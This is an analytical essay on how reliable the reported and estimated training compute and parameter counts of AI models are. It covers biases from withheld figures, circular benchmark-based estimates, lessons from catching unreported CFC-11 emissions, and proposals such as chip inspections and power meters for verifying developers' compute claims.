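The reported maximum is the same every year, although it comes from a different developer each time and the true maximum grows eightfold. A line fitted to all ten reported values grows by a factor of 1.41 a year instead of 2. If one developer chosen at random had withheld its value each year instead, the reported maximum would have been correct in most years and half the true value in the others, with no tendency to flatten.

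The line would also keep rising if the same developers had always withheld their counts. If developer A had never published anything and the others had published everything, the reported maximum would be half the true one every year and would still double annually. The plateau appears because developers switch from publishing to withholding as their models grow. In the real data, reported counts level off at about the time the leading developers stopped publishing them, which is good reason to doubt that the models stopped growing.

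Part of the plateau may still be real. GPT-4o was probably smaller than GPT-4, and Transformer describes two temporary limits on pretraining in 2025: companies had run short of chips, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. However, Li estimated from tests of obscure knowledge that several closed models have 2 to 5 trillion total parameters, though with wide intervals. The largest models have therefore probably grown past 1 trillion parameters, but their growth rate is unknown.

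Estimated compute is starting to show the same problem. Fourteen months after its release, Grok 4 was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI, although growth of 5 times a year would have raised the maximum more than sixfold in that time. *My picture of the present in AI*, on the forum LessWrong, includes an informal estimate of about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos, and *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, on the same forum, gives 1.3 × 10²⁷. Either figure would be at least double Grok 4's, but both are guesses based on typical data center sizes, so they are weak evidence that growth continued.

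### Gaps that bias the trend in other ways

Unlike secrecy, which mostly hides large models, delays in data collection mostly hide small ones. According to its inclusion rules, Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. The newest part of the database therefore contains too few small models, which makes the recent average too high and the fitted growth too fast. For this reason, Kumar and Manning left out 2024 and fitted their trend to 296 models from 2017 to 2023. They also warn that their median forecasts tend to be too low, especially for models far below the frontier, because such models are less likely to qualify as notable.

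Missing compute values also affect forecasts of how many models companies will release. The number of notable base models has grown by 12 percent a year since 2010, while the number with a known compute value has grown by 18 percent. Epoch AI extrapolated both series to 2030 and got 155 notable base models and 140 with known compute. This difference is small compared with the difference between its investment scenarios. But if both growth rates continued, the share of models with known compute would rise from 63 percent in 2023 to 90 percent in 2030 and exceed 100 percent by 2032, which is impossible. Part of the faster growth must therefore come from improving coverage, which cannot continue indefinitely.

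A third case comes from Epoch AI's analysis of why training compute has grown since 2018. For leading models, hardware speed grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and the length of training by 1.53, which multiply to 3.65. When Epoch AI used only models with all three values, the product grew by a factor of 4.27 a year. It attributes the lower figure to each column missing values for different models. Over six years, the gap between the two rates compounds to a factor of about 2.6, although both come from the same database.

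### Comparing American and Chinese models

Stanford HAI's chart shows American models using more training compute than Chinese ones, but Stanford HAI cautions that the comparison for recent years "cannot be fully substantiated", because developers of the American models have not reported their compute directly. Much of the apparent gap therefore depends on how accurately outsiders have estimated the American models' compute.

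When an analyst divides one uncertain value by another, the errors combine. Suppose the 90 percent interval is a factor of 3 either way for a Chinese model's compute and a factor of 10 for an American model's. If the errors are independent, the interval for the ratio between them is about a factor of 13. If the American interval is a factor of 31 instead, the ratio's interval is about a factor of 37.

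Individual estimates can be better than these generic intervals. Epoch AI puts Doubao-pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on its parameter count and dataset size. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which it marks as speculative, is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. If so, Claude Opus 4 used two to eight times as much compute as Doubao-pro. Some of that gap reflects ordinary growth, since Doubao-pro came out months earlier.

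So the evidence that the United States leads is stronger than the evidence for any particular size of lead. It is even harder to tell whether the lead is growing or shrinking, because that requires a growth rate for each country over a few recent years, when most of the leading American values are estimates.

### Random errors in the estimates

Random errors are as likely to be too high as too low, and the error in one estimate says nothing about the error in the next. They partly cancel out when analysts fit a line to many models. The uncertainty that remains in the slope, its standard error, is approximately:

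standard error = σ ÷ (√n × spread of dates)

Here σ is the typical error of one value, in orders of magnitude, n is the number of models, and the spread is the standard deviation of their release dates. Suppose the true growth rate is fivefold a year and 20 models come out evenly over three years, which gives a spread of 0.87 years.

If each value has a 90 percent interval of a factor of 3 either way, σ is log₁₀(3) ÷ 1.645, or 0.29, because 90 percent of values in a normal distribution lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the average. The standard error of the slope is then 0.29 ÷ (4.47 × 0.87), or 0.075. Multiplying by 1.645 again gives a 90 percent range of 0.70 ± 0.12, or growth of 3.8 to 6.6 times a year.

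The table repeats the calculation for the intervals of Epoch AI's other two confidence grades and for the same 20 models spread over shorter and longer periods.

| Interval on every value, either way | 2 years | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 to 7.7 | 3.8 to 6.6 | 4.6 to 5.4 |
| 10× | 2.0 to 12.2 | 2.8 to 9.1 | 4.2 to 6.0 |
| 31× | 1.3 to 18.9 | 2.1 to 12.1 | 3.8 to 6.5 |

Three years of data are enough to show that compute is growing severalfold each year if the estimates are among the best, but with the worst estimates, the same data are consistent with both a doubling and a twelvefold increase each year. Ten years of data give a useful growth rate even with the worst estimates.

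Real fits are less precise than the table suggests, because companies also choose to train models of very different sizes. When Epoch AI fitted only the notable models from February 2022 to May 2024, its central estimate for growth in training compute was 4.4 times a year, close to the 4.1 for the whole period since 2010. But the 90 percent interval was 1.5 to 11.8, compared with 3.7 to 4.6 for the whole period. At 1.5 times a year, compute doubles every 20 months, and at 11.8 times a year, it doubles every three and a half months. Epoch AI concluded that the earlier trend had held, but its data are also consistent with a sharp slowdown or acceleration.

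Small samples add to the uncertainty. When the analysts fitted a line only to OpenAI's main GPT models, they estimated growth of 10.9 times a year, with an interval of 4.0 to 62.6. The fit used five models, and the analysts recommend against relying on it.

Errors at the ends of a series affect the slope most. In the three-year example, recording the last of the 20 models at ten times its true compute would raise the fitted growth from 5 to 6.2 times a year, while the same mistake for a model in the middle would hardly change it. The newest leading models, which are at the end of the series, also have the least reliable estimates.

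Epoch AI calculated its intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the list of models and fitting a line to each. Random errors add scatter to the data, so the intervals already reflect them. The intervals do not account for models missing from the list or for errors shared by many estimates.

An interval also applies only to the period and models used to estimate it. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 95 percent interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives 3.5 times a year, which is outside that interval. Cost growth may have sped up, or the two figures may cover different models.

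### Errors that many estimates share

Adding more models does not reduce an error that affects all of them in the same way. The simplest example is an error in utilization, which analysts usually have to assume.

Suppose analysts assume 40 percent utilization for every model, but engineers get better at keeping chips busy and true utilization rises by 10 percent a year. If true compute grows 5 times a year, estimated compute grows only 5 ÷ 1.1, or about 4.5 times, because the estimates miss that improvement. With 2,000 models over three years instead of 20, each with an interval of a factor of 3, the random errors would almost cancel out. The 90 percent range for the growth rate would then be 4.4 to 4.7, which excludes the true rate of 5.

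A drift of this size is plausible. Among the 22 models in Epoch AI's growth analysis with a utilization value, utilization grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year (90 percent interval 1.0 to 1.2). The analysts left this trend out of their main results because it was slight and the sample was small. Such a drift must end eventually. At 10 percent a year, utilization would climb from 30 to 50 percent, the usual range for large runs, in just over five years.

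Changing the assumed number format can have a larger effect in a single step. The calculation for Mythos on LessWrong assumes a data center section using 300 megawatts, or about 200,000 H100 chips, running for three months at 40 percent utilization. It also assumes that developers now pretrain with 8-bit numbers, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With 16-bit numbers, the same chips would perform half as many operations. If an analyst used the 16-bit assumption for earlier models and switched to 8-bit for all models from 2026, the compute estimates for the newer models would double. If the 8-bit assumption was wrong, that doubling would look like growth.

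Compute estimates based on benchmark scores can drift too. If better training methods halve the compute needed for a given score each year, a curve that is never updated will overestimate the compute of new models by a factor that doubles each year. Compute that actually grew 5 times a year would then appear to grow 10 times a year. Epoch AI's restriction to efficient recent models reduces this drift but may not remove it.

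### Circular estimates

Researchers often use the database to study how strongly training compute predicts benchmark scores, but this is circular for models whose compute analysts inferred from those same scores. For example, three closed models might all have used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP but scored 60, 72 and 84 on a test because their training data differed in quality. An analyst using a curve on which 12 points correspond to a tenfold increase in compute might estimate that they used 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP. A chart of these estimates would show a perfect relationship between compute and performance, although compute had nothing to do with the differences in score.

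Epoch AI therefore tells users to exclude benchmark-based values from any study of compute and benchmarks, and its database has a field for the estimation method that they can use to filter these values out. Analysts turn to benchmark scores when a developer discloses almost nothing else, so removing these values leaves a sample with fewer closed models. The relationship that researchers find may then apply mainly to developers who publish.

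Some values are only partly circular. The estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra combines benchmark scores with known hardware details. Epoch AI used that model and GPT-4 to check its projection from GPT-3. At growth of 4 times a year, the largest model would have used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2023, when Gemini Ultra came out. At 5 times a year, it would have used 8 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI treated the closeness of these predictions to Gemini Ultra's "actual" compute as support for the trend, but that figure was itself an estimate.

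The check also used growth rates fitted to data that included the period being predicted. The analysts repeated the exercise using only models released before GPT-3 and found growth rates of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. Rounded to 3 and 7, these rates give predictions from 1.4 × 10²⁵ to 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP by December 2023. The estimate for Gemini Ultra falls within that range, but many other values would too.

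Other estimates assume that compute grows. Epoch AI reasons that Claude Opus 4, as a larger model, almost certainly used more compute than the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that its scale could be comparable to "next-generation" models such as GPT-4.5. This reasoning is sensible for guessing one model's compute, but it is much less useful as evidence of a trend, because an analyst who expects each generation to be larger will tend to record a larger number for it.

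Estimates also determine which models count as frontier models, which are those in the top five or top ten by compute at release. A model may be left out because its estimate is too low or included because its estimate is too high. The growth rate also depends on the definition used. Under a definition Epoch AI used in 2022, which selected models well above the average for their period, the growth rate for large models from 2010 to May 2024 would have been 3.7 times a year. Under the top-ten definition it is 5.3, and the two 90 percent intervals do not overlap.

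This selection carries over into later studies. Epoch AI's analysis of how long training runs can become started with language models released after 2020 that were in the top five by compute, and kept the 38 for which it had an estimate of training time. From these, it projected that the longest runs would reach about nine months around 2027, the point beyond which longer training stops making economic sense. Whether a model was included therefore depended on its compute, which may have been estimated, and on what was known about its training time.

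Picking the highest estimates creates a further bias. Suppose ten models used the same amount of compute. If each estimate has an interval of a factor of 3 either way, the highest of the ten is typically 2.8 times the true value. With intervals of a factor of 31, it is about 25 times the true value. The recorded maximum could therefore rise ninefold only because developers disclosed less and the estimates became less precise. Analysts would probably reject some of the highest values as implausible, so the effect should be smaller in practice. This bias works in the opposite direction from the one in the parameter plateau.

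A chart that shows only the record holder at each date is a running maximum, which cannot fall, so one large overestimate remains the record until somebody corrects it or a bigger model overtakes it. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* plots such a chart from Epoch AI's estimates and warns in the text that values for recent and undisclosed models may change.

### Why long trends are more reliable

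The best defense of these data is that compute has grown by far more than plausible mistakes about utilization or number formats could explain. Since 2020, the compute used for the top five language models has increased roughly 10,000-fold, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. If the latest estimates were all three times too high, the true increase would still be about 3,300-fold, and growth would be 4.1 times a year instead of 5.

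The length of the period explains why. If the error shared by the estimates changes by a factor of F over T years, it multiplies or divides the apparent yearly growth by F^(1/T). The table shows the yearly growth a chart would show if true growth were fivefold a year. The lower figure applies when the estimates become too low by the end of the period, and the higher figure when they become too high.

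| Change in the common error | Over 2 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.9 or 8.7 | 4.5 or 5.6 |
| 10× | 1.6 or 15.8 | 4.0 or 6.3 |
| 31× | 0.9 or 27.8 | 3.5 or 7.0 |

A threefold shift in the estimates has little effect on a growth trend measured over a decade, but over two years it can make steady growth look like a marked slowdown or acceleration. Such a shift is also more likely in recent data, because reported values are scarcer toward the end of the series. People who ask whether scaling has slowed or whether one country is catching up with another usually want to know about recent growth.

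The defense works only if the errors stay limited in size. In the invented example, the true maximum was twice the reported one in the second year, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. If developers keep withholding their largest values and nobody estimates them, the gap keeps growing, and a longer series makes the result worse.

### Better charts and fits

The simplest improvement is to draw an interval around each estimate. The question marks on Epoch AI's chart of models are helpful but do not show that a Speculative value could be 31 times too high or too low. Epoch AI gives 90 percent intervals in its newer data on AI developers' computing capacity, so readers can see that some companies' growth is much less certain than others'.

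Charts should also show where values are missing. The model explorer displays only models for which Epoch AI has an estimate of the charted quantity. A model with a withheld parameter count and no estimate therefore does not appear on a chart of parameter counts, and the plateau looks as if it were based on complete data. A row of small marks along the date axis, one for each leading model without a value, would show readers where the data are sparse.

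Epoch AI's database lists the estimation method for 1,449 models, so analysts can fit one trend line to reported values and another to estimated ones. If the two lines agree, the estimates are probably not creating the trend. If they differ, the estimates may be bad, or the companies that publish values may really differ from those that don't. Analysts can't tell which from the chart alone.

Another option is to give reliable values more weight. The usual rule weights each value by the inverse square of its typical error, so a Speculative estimate would count about a tenth as much as a Confident one. This reduces random error, but it would also let well-documented open-weight models dominate the recent part of the line. The line would then reflect the best-documented models more than the largest ones.

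To account for errors shared across models, analysts can simulate the whole dataset many times. In each simulation, they draw a separate random error for every model and one drift in utilization that applies to all of them, then refit the line. The spread of the resulting slopes reflects both kinds of error. Analysts have to use judgment to choose a plausible range for the drift, but leaving the drift out assumes that it is zero.

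When a value is missing altogether, giving a range is more honest than leaving a gap. In the fourth year of the invented example, an analyst could assume that each model of undisclosed size is at least as large as the last one its developer reported, so the true maximum is at least 0.8 trillion parameters. If the available hardware could not support more than 10 trillion, the maximum grew by a factor of between 1 and 2.3 a year. That range is wide, but unlike the flat line of reported values, it includes the true rate of 2.

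The same method gives a rough range for the largest training run completed by the end of March 2026. The lower limit is Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The upper limit is the 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP calculated earlier for half of OpenAI's chips running for 90 days from the end of 2025. This range is consistent both with no growth since Grok 4's release and with growth of 5 times a year, which would have produced a run of about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

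## How far the resulting evidence compares with independent measurement

Nobody outside an AI company measures training compute directly. Outsiders estimate it from evidence such as chips and electricity use, or rely on the company's figure, and they have few ways to detect errors in either. Climate scientists face a similar problem with national emission inventories, which governments compile themselves, but they can check some of those inventories against atmospheric measurements. In the best-known case, air samples revealed large emissions of a banned gas that no government had reported.

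### Four kinds of evidence

An error that someone soon notices does little harm to a trend series. The table gives examples of errors that could last for years.

| Kind of evidence | Example | Error that could go unnoticed | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement by outsiders | Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa | A fault in the reference gases that all stations share | A group with its own reference gases |
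| Inference from traces | Chips at Colossus, from satellite images | Counting chips for a developer that has rented them to another | A published contract |
| Voluntary statement | Meta's chip-hours for Llama 2 | A false figure, or a true one that leaves out part of the training | A conflict with the company's other figures |
| Statement under legal duty | A notification to the European Commission | The same errors, if nobody audits the figure | An inspection, a lawsuit or a whistleblower |

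There is hardly any direct measurement of closed models. The nearest example is from 2024, when researchers recovered the widths of OpenAI models and OpenAI confirmed them, but width is only one of several numbers that determine training compute.

Meta's chip-hours are far more precise than anything a satellite image can show, but the table does not rank the evidence by precision. Physical traces limit how wrong an estimate can be, because a developer cannot train on chips that don't exist. A statement alone sets no such limit, because the developer can write down any number.

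A legal duty increases the penalty for a false statement, but it helps detect one only if someone checks. Auditors examine the annual accounts in a prospectus, but no public report describes a similar check of the compute totals sent to the European Commission.

### How much a report should change a belief

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, where odds of 3 to 1 mean a probability of 75 percent:

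odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. If a company would make the same statement whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1 and the statement is not evidence that it is true.

Suppose a developer announces that its new model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which keeps it below the European threshold for extra rules. Before the announcement, an analyst thought there was a 50 percent chance that this was true. The analyst estimates that the company would make the claim with a probability of 95 percent if it were true and 60 percent if it were false, since it would want to avoid the rules either way. The announcement is therefore about 1.6 times as likely if the claim is true (0.95 ÷ 0.60). This moves the odds from even to about 1.6 to 1, and raises the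 probability from 50 to only 61 percent.

The table shows cases in which the company's incentives change or an auditor checks its reports. The auditor passes every true report and catches nine in ten false ones. All the probabilities are invented.

| Situation | Chance of the report if true | Chance of the report if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company gains from a low figure, no check | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 61% |
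| The same, with a fine for false reports | 95% | 20% | 4.8 | 83% |
| The same, with an auditor but no fine | 95% | 6% | 16 | 94% |
| The same, with both | 95% | 2% | 48 | 98% |
| Company gains from a high figure, no check | 50% | 2% | 25 | 96% |

The company in the last row wants investors to see it as a leader, so it has no reason to understate its compute. An unchecked report against its own interest is therefore slightly more persuasive than an audited one in its favor. Similarly, OpenAI has an interest in understating its rival's compute, so the 1.4 GW in its memo is better evidence that Anthropic had at least that much power than that it had no more.

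The result also depends on the auditor's skill and independence. An auditor who caught only three in ten false reports would raise the probability to 69 percent instead of 94.

The chance of a false report is the hardest number to justify. Nobody has a record of how often AI companies misstate their compute, because no outsider has been able to compare a closed model's stated total with the true one. By contrast, researchers can measure how often an instrument gives a false reading by testing it on known cases.

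*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) evaluates a method for detecting training with a power meter outside a data center. During training, chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the site's power use rise and fall at the same rate. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of the training runs that an operator made no effort to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 96. An alarm would raise an analyst's estimated probability of training from 1 percent to 49 percent, or from 10 percent to 91 percent. This is strong evidence, but the method has not yet been tested on data from a real multi-chip facility, and it detects whether a site is training a model, not how much compute the training takes.

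### When two estimates agree

How much evidence a second, matching report adds depends on its likelihood ratio given the first report, which is how many times more likely the match is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose one report with a ratio of 4 raises the probability of a claim from 50 to 80 percent. A second, independent report with the same ratio would raise it to 94 percent. But if both reports came from the same internal spreadsheet, the second would probably match the first even if the spreadsheet were wrong. If it matched 95 percent of the time when the claim was true and 90 percent when it was false, it would raise the probability only from 80 to 81 percent.

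Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 in two ways, from the company's power figure and from reported spending, and the results differ by about 6 percent. The two sources are only partly independent, because OpenAI published the power figure and the spending totals came from press reports that probably relied on someone with access to OpenAI's finances.

The agreement helps check the conversions from watts and from dollars to chips, because if only one had been wrong by a factor of two, the results would probably have disagreed. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI's own numbers are right, but it still counts for something, because a company that wants to impress investors might exaggerate its capacity but has little reason to exaggerate its costs.

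The match is less impressive because of how the analysts interpreted the power figure. They decided that it covered only computing equipment, partly because the alternative gave a capacity that seemed too low. In judging what was plausible, they may have relied on knowledge from the other source, which would make the two sources more likely to agree whether or not the interpretation was correct.

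The two estimates may also cover different sets of chips. Epoch AI is unsure whether OpenAI's power figure includes chips that Microsoft uses to run its own services with OpenAI's models, though it thinks this is unlikely. Those chips could amount to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI did not pay for them in 2025, so the estimate based on its spending would exclude them. If the power figure included them, the close match would partly be a coincidence.

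Records kept by the other side of a transaction are more independent. Amazon stated that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, which would use about 1.2 GW. If half of Anthropic's supposed 1.4 GW went to such chips, Anthropic was using about 58 percent of the deployed chips, which is believable for their largest outside customer. This check is loose because, with the same half share, it would have ruled out any total above 2.4 GW but would not have caught one that was 30 percent too high.

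### Emission inventories and the atmosphere

A developer's compute report is more comparable to a national emission inventory than to the carbon dioxide concentration measured at Mauna Loa. Governments compile inventories from their own statistics on fuel, industry, farming and forests, so the numbers come from the emitting country, just as compute figures come from the developer.

Scientists can check a greenhouse gas inventory with an atmospheric inversion. They start with an assumed map of emissions, use a model of the winds to calculate the gas concentrations it would produce, and adjust the map until the calculated concentrations match the measured ones. *Global greenhouse gas reconciliation 2022* (Deng, Ciais and colleagues, 2025) compared inventories with 22 global inversions for carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide. Among other differences, it found that land in Russia and Canada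 had recently absorbed more carbon than those countries' inventories reported.

International guidelines encourage countries to compare their greenhouse gas inventories with independent evidence but don't require it. Only a few, including Switzerland, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Australia, have added inversions, which estimate emissions from atmospheric measurements. Industrialized countries report every year, with a lag of about 18 months. Developing countries have reported less often and in less detail, though new rules were due to bring them into a regular system in 2024.

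For carbon dioxide, Deng and colleagues subtracted the same fossil fuel total, 9.7 billion tonnes of carbon for 2021, from every inversion and treated it as exact. They then compared the remainder with what countries reported for their land, so the comparison does not test fossil fuel emissions. The fossil fuel total itself uses governments' own reports for industrialized countries.

Inversions also tend to stay close to the map they start from, so if that map is built from an inventory, the result can appear to confirm the inventory. Rerunning the inversion from a different map, as modelers have done for methane, shows how much the starting map affects the result. Using compute estimates based on benchmark scores to study benchmarks creates a similar problem.

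### How scientists caught unreported CFC-11

Atmospheric measurements are a better check on a gas with no natural source. CFC-11 is one such gas, which manufacturers used in making insulating foam. It destroys ozone, so the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, required countries to stop producing CFCs by 2010. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam still leaked the gas, but the leaks should have shrunk as less gas remained in it, and the concentration in the air should have fallen faster and faster.

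Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, showed the opposite. The concentration of CFC-11 fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from 2015 to 2017. All three of NOAA's measurement systems recorded the slowdown, and other long-lived gases showed no change as large or as sustained.

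Further evidence pointed to a source in the Northern Hemisphere, where the average concentration had risen relative to the south, with the gap growing by 50 percent after 2012. At Mauna Loa, air with high levels of CFC-11 also began to contain high levels of two other industrial chemicals that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. Calculations of where the winds had come from also pointed to eastern Asia.

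To estimate the size of the emissions, the scientists used a simple balance:

emissions = amount destroyed in the atmosphere + change in the atmospheric total

A molecule of CFC-11 survives for about 57.5 years on average, so the amount destroyed each year can be calculated from the amount in the air. This gave average emissions of 54 gigagrams (54,000 tonnes) a year for 2002 to 2012 and 67 for 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13 ± 5. More detailed models showed that changes in air circulation had contributed to the slowdown, so the true increase might have been as little as half that. But no simulation with constant emissions reproduced the growing gap between the hemispheres.

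Montzka and colleagues then considered innocent explanations. Old foam could be the source only if the share of its gas that leaked each year had doubled over 15 years. Accidental production in other chemical processes seemed too small. They concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11 and not reporting it.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) narrowed down where the emissions came from using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, which are close enough to pick up pollution from particular parts of China. They found that emissions from eastern China were 7 ± 3 gigagrams a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This rise made up at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase.

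The measurements could not show which industry was responsible for the CFC emissions. According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, that evidence came from the *New York Times* and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, which had reported that Chinese foam makers were using the gas, and from Chinese authorities, who had found and closed some illegal plants.

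Two later studies, which NOAA (2021) summarizes, found that global emissions dropped sharply from 2018 to 2019, by about as much as they had risen. Emissions from eastern China fell to their pre-2013 level, which accounted for 60 ± 30 percent of the global decline. Scientists could therefore use the same instruments that had revealed the problem to confirm that it had largely ended.

Even this success had limits. More than five years passed between the start of the increase and the 2018 paper. The total amount of illegal CFC-11 is still unknown, because the atmosphere contains only the gas that has escaped, and much of the rest may be sealed inside new foam.

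### What could play the atmosphere's part for compute

CFC-11 from every factory mixes into the same atmosphere, where anyone can sample it. It has no natural sources, and scientists can calculate emissions from its concentration because they know how long it lasts in the air. An independent check on training compute would need a trace with similar properties.

Electricity use could provide independent evidence of AI computing because every operation uses some, but there is no single place where an outsider can sample it. Grid companies and their customers hold the records, and other users have similar patterns of demand. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI hardware, lists smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals among the sites with a steady load. It also cites an estimate, made with only 70 percent confidence, of between 335 and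 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and says this is probably an undercount.

A developer could also spread a run across many smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of groups of about 5,000 chips working together. At the 1,453 watts per H100 that Epoch AI uses, each group would draw about 7 MW and would not appear in a list of sites above 10 MW.

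The conversion from energy to compute is a further problem. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the relationship as:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

An outside meter records only total energy use. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the voltage and even the values the chip is multiplying, all of which the operator controls. An operator could run its declared work efficiently, overstate the energy that work used, and put the difference toward hidden work.

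On Nvidia A100 chips, the researchers calculated that a power meter alone could fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of what the machine could do in its declared format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work might use a faster format. This worst case may not be achievable in practice, but a schedule they tested could hide at least 41 percent. Most AI companies are secretive about their compute but not determined to deceive an inspector, so a meter might work better on them. It would still record the operations the chips performed, including wasted ones, rather than the compute that went into a model.

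Chips are easier to count than operations because only a few companies make the most advanced ones. A chip count gives an upper limit on the compute of all developers combined, but that limit is far too high to check the total reported for a particular model. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about 7 percent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. On that estimate, OpenAI could have claimed ten times the true compute for those runs without exceeding the capacity it paid for.

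### Proposals for verifying compute claims

Researchers have tried to design such a check because none exists naturally. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into two parts. Inspectors must confirm that a company's declared computing happened as described, and that the company did no undeclared large-scale computing. The first part matters more for a trend series, provided that companies declare all their important models.

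Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed the first detailed scheme, which has four steps:

1. At random moments, each chip saves a fingerprint of the model parameters in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, read the fingerprints and ask for the matching transcripts.
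4. The inspectors and the developer rerun parts of the training to confirm that the transcript leads to the saved parameters.

An authentic transcript would show how much compute the run took. Inspectors would see the fingerprints and the results of the checks but not the data or the model, which would protect trade secrets. Governments would track every advanced chip from the factory onward to stop companies from keeping secret chips.

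The number of inspections depends on how large a share of the chips holds evidence of the run. If that share is q, inspectors who want a 90 percent chance of finding at least one such chip need a sample of:

s = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − q)

Inspectors need to check about 230 chips if 1 percent of them hold evidence of a training run, and about 2,300 if 0.1 percent do. Large runs are the easiest to catch because they leave evidence on a larger share of chips. Shavit calculated that finding a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a world with ten million advanced chips would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

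The scheme does not yet work. Many existing chips lack the necessary security features, and nobody has shown that inspectors could reliably detect a forged transcript. Scientists also use the same chips for other work, such as climate modeling. That work would need an exemption, which a cheating developer could exploit.

Baker and colleagues later described six other sources of evidence that are largely independent of one another: security features inside chips, devices that monitor the traffic between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start soonest. The technical methods could be evaded until engineers built and tested equipment that mostly does not exist yet.

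Kimpson and colleagues find that a power meter leaves less room for hidden work when inspectors can also rerun the declared work under known conditions. In the most favorable case, the hidden work that cannot be ruled out falls from 116 percent of capacity to 5.9 percent. Over a full day, their training detector caught at least 87 percent of runs that used the best evasion strategy they found. In small tests, operators using that strategy needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to train an equally good model.

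### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Most outside scrutiny of AI models concerns what they can do. Wan and colleagues found that only some developers let third parties test their models before release, and such tests give no definite measure of training compute. Financial auditors see invoices for chips and cloud services but have no reason to calculate the FLOP for each model. Auditors under the Illinois law may have to do so from 2028.

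In September 2026, leading laboratories promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company. Their access would determine what they could confirm about compute. An evaluator who sees only the finished model learns about its abilities, but one who can read the records of the software that assigns chips to jobs could add up the chip-hours for each run, look up the actual utilization and compare the result with the company's total. Even this evaluator would depend on the company to show them every cluster and rented chip.

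| Check | What it could confirm about compute | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Financial audit | Total payments for chips and cloud services | The compute for each model |
| Embedded evaluator with job records | Chip-hours and utilization for each run | Clusters the company does not show |
| Power meter | An upper limit on work at one site | Work at other sites |
| Rerunning parts of a declared run | That the run produced the model as described | Undeclared runs |
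| Random chip inspections | That registered chips did no large undeclared run | Unregistered chips |

For trend data, an embedded evaluator with job records would be the most useful of these, and the company could provide that access without new hardware. The evaluator would only need to state publicly that the company's total was accurate to within 30 percent, and could keep sensitive details private. If confidentiality terms prevented even that statement, the audit would add nothing to the public record.

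### Whether outside estimates are good enough

Some analysts would argue that studying trends doesn't require independent measurement, because outsiders can already estimate compute well enough. The 90 percent interval for OpenAI's total capacity is within about 30 percent of the central estimate, and errors of that size hardly matter when training compute grows severalfold each year.

This view may be right about the training compute of closed models, but developers have not yet disclosed the figures needed to test it. They could easily do so by releasing the totals for old models such as GPT-4. If Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals are accurate, there is only a 7 percent chance that seven or fewer of ten independent disclosures would fall inside them, so even a small batch could expose intervals that are much too narrow. But the test would be less reliable if developers released only the totals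 that suited them, as they might.

Even the values that companies reported were never independent measurements, which is one problem with the view that a series without them is no longer a measurement. The early series looked solid mainly because companies were willing to publish and had little reason to mislead.

A number can be usable evidence even if it is inferred. Nobody reported the extra CFC-11 emissions, and Montzka and colleagues calculated them with a model. They could trust the model partly because it also fitted the late 1990s, when emissions and the difference in concentration between the hemispheres were at similar levels, so their estimate lay within the range where they had already tested the method.

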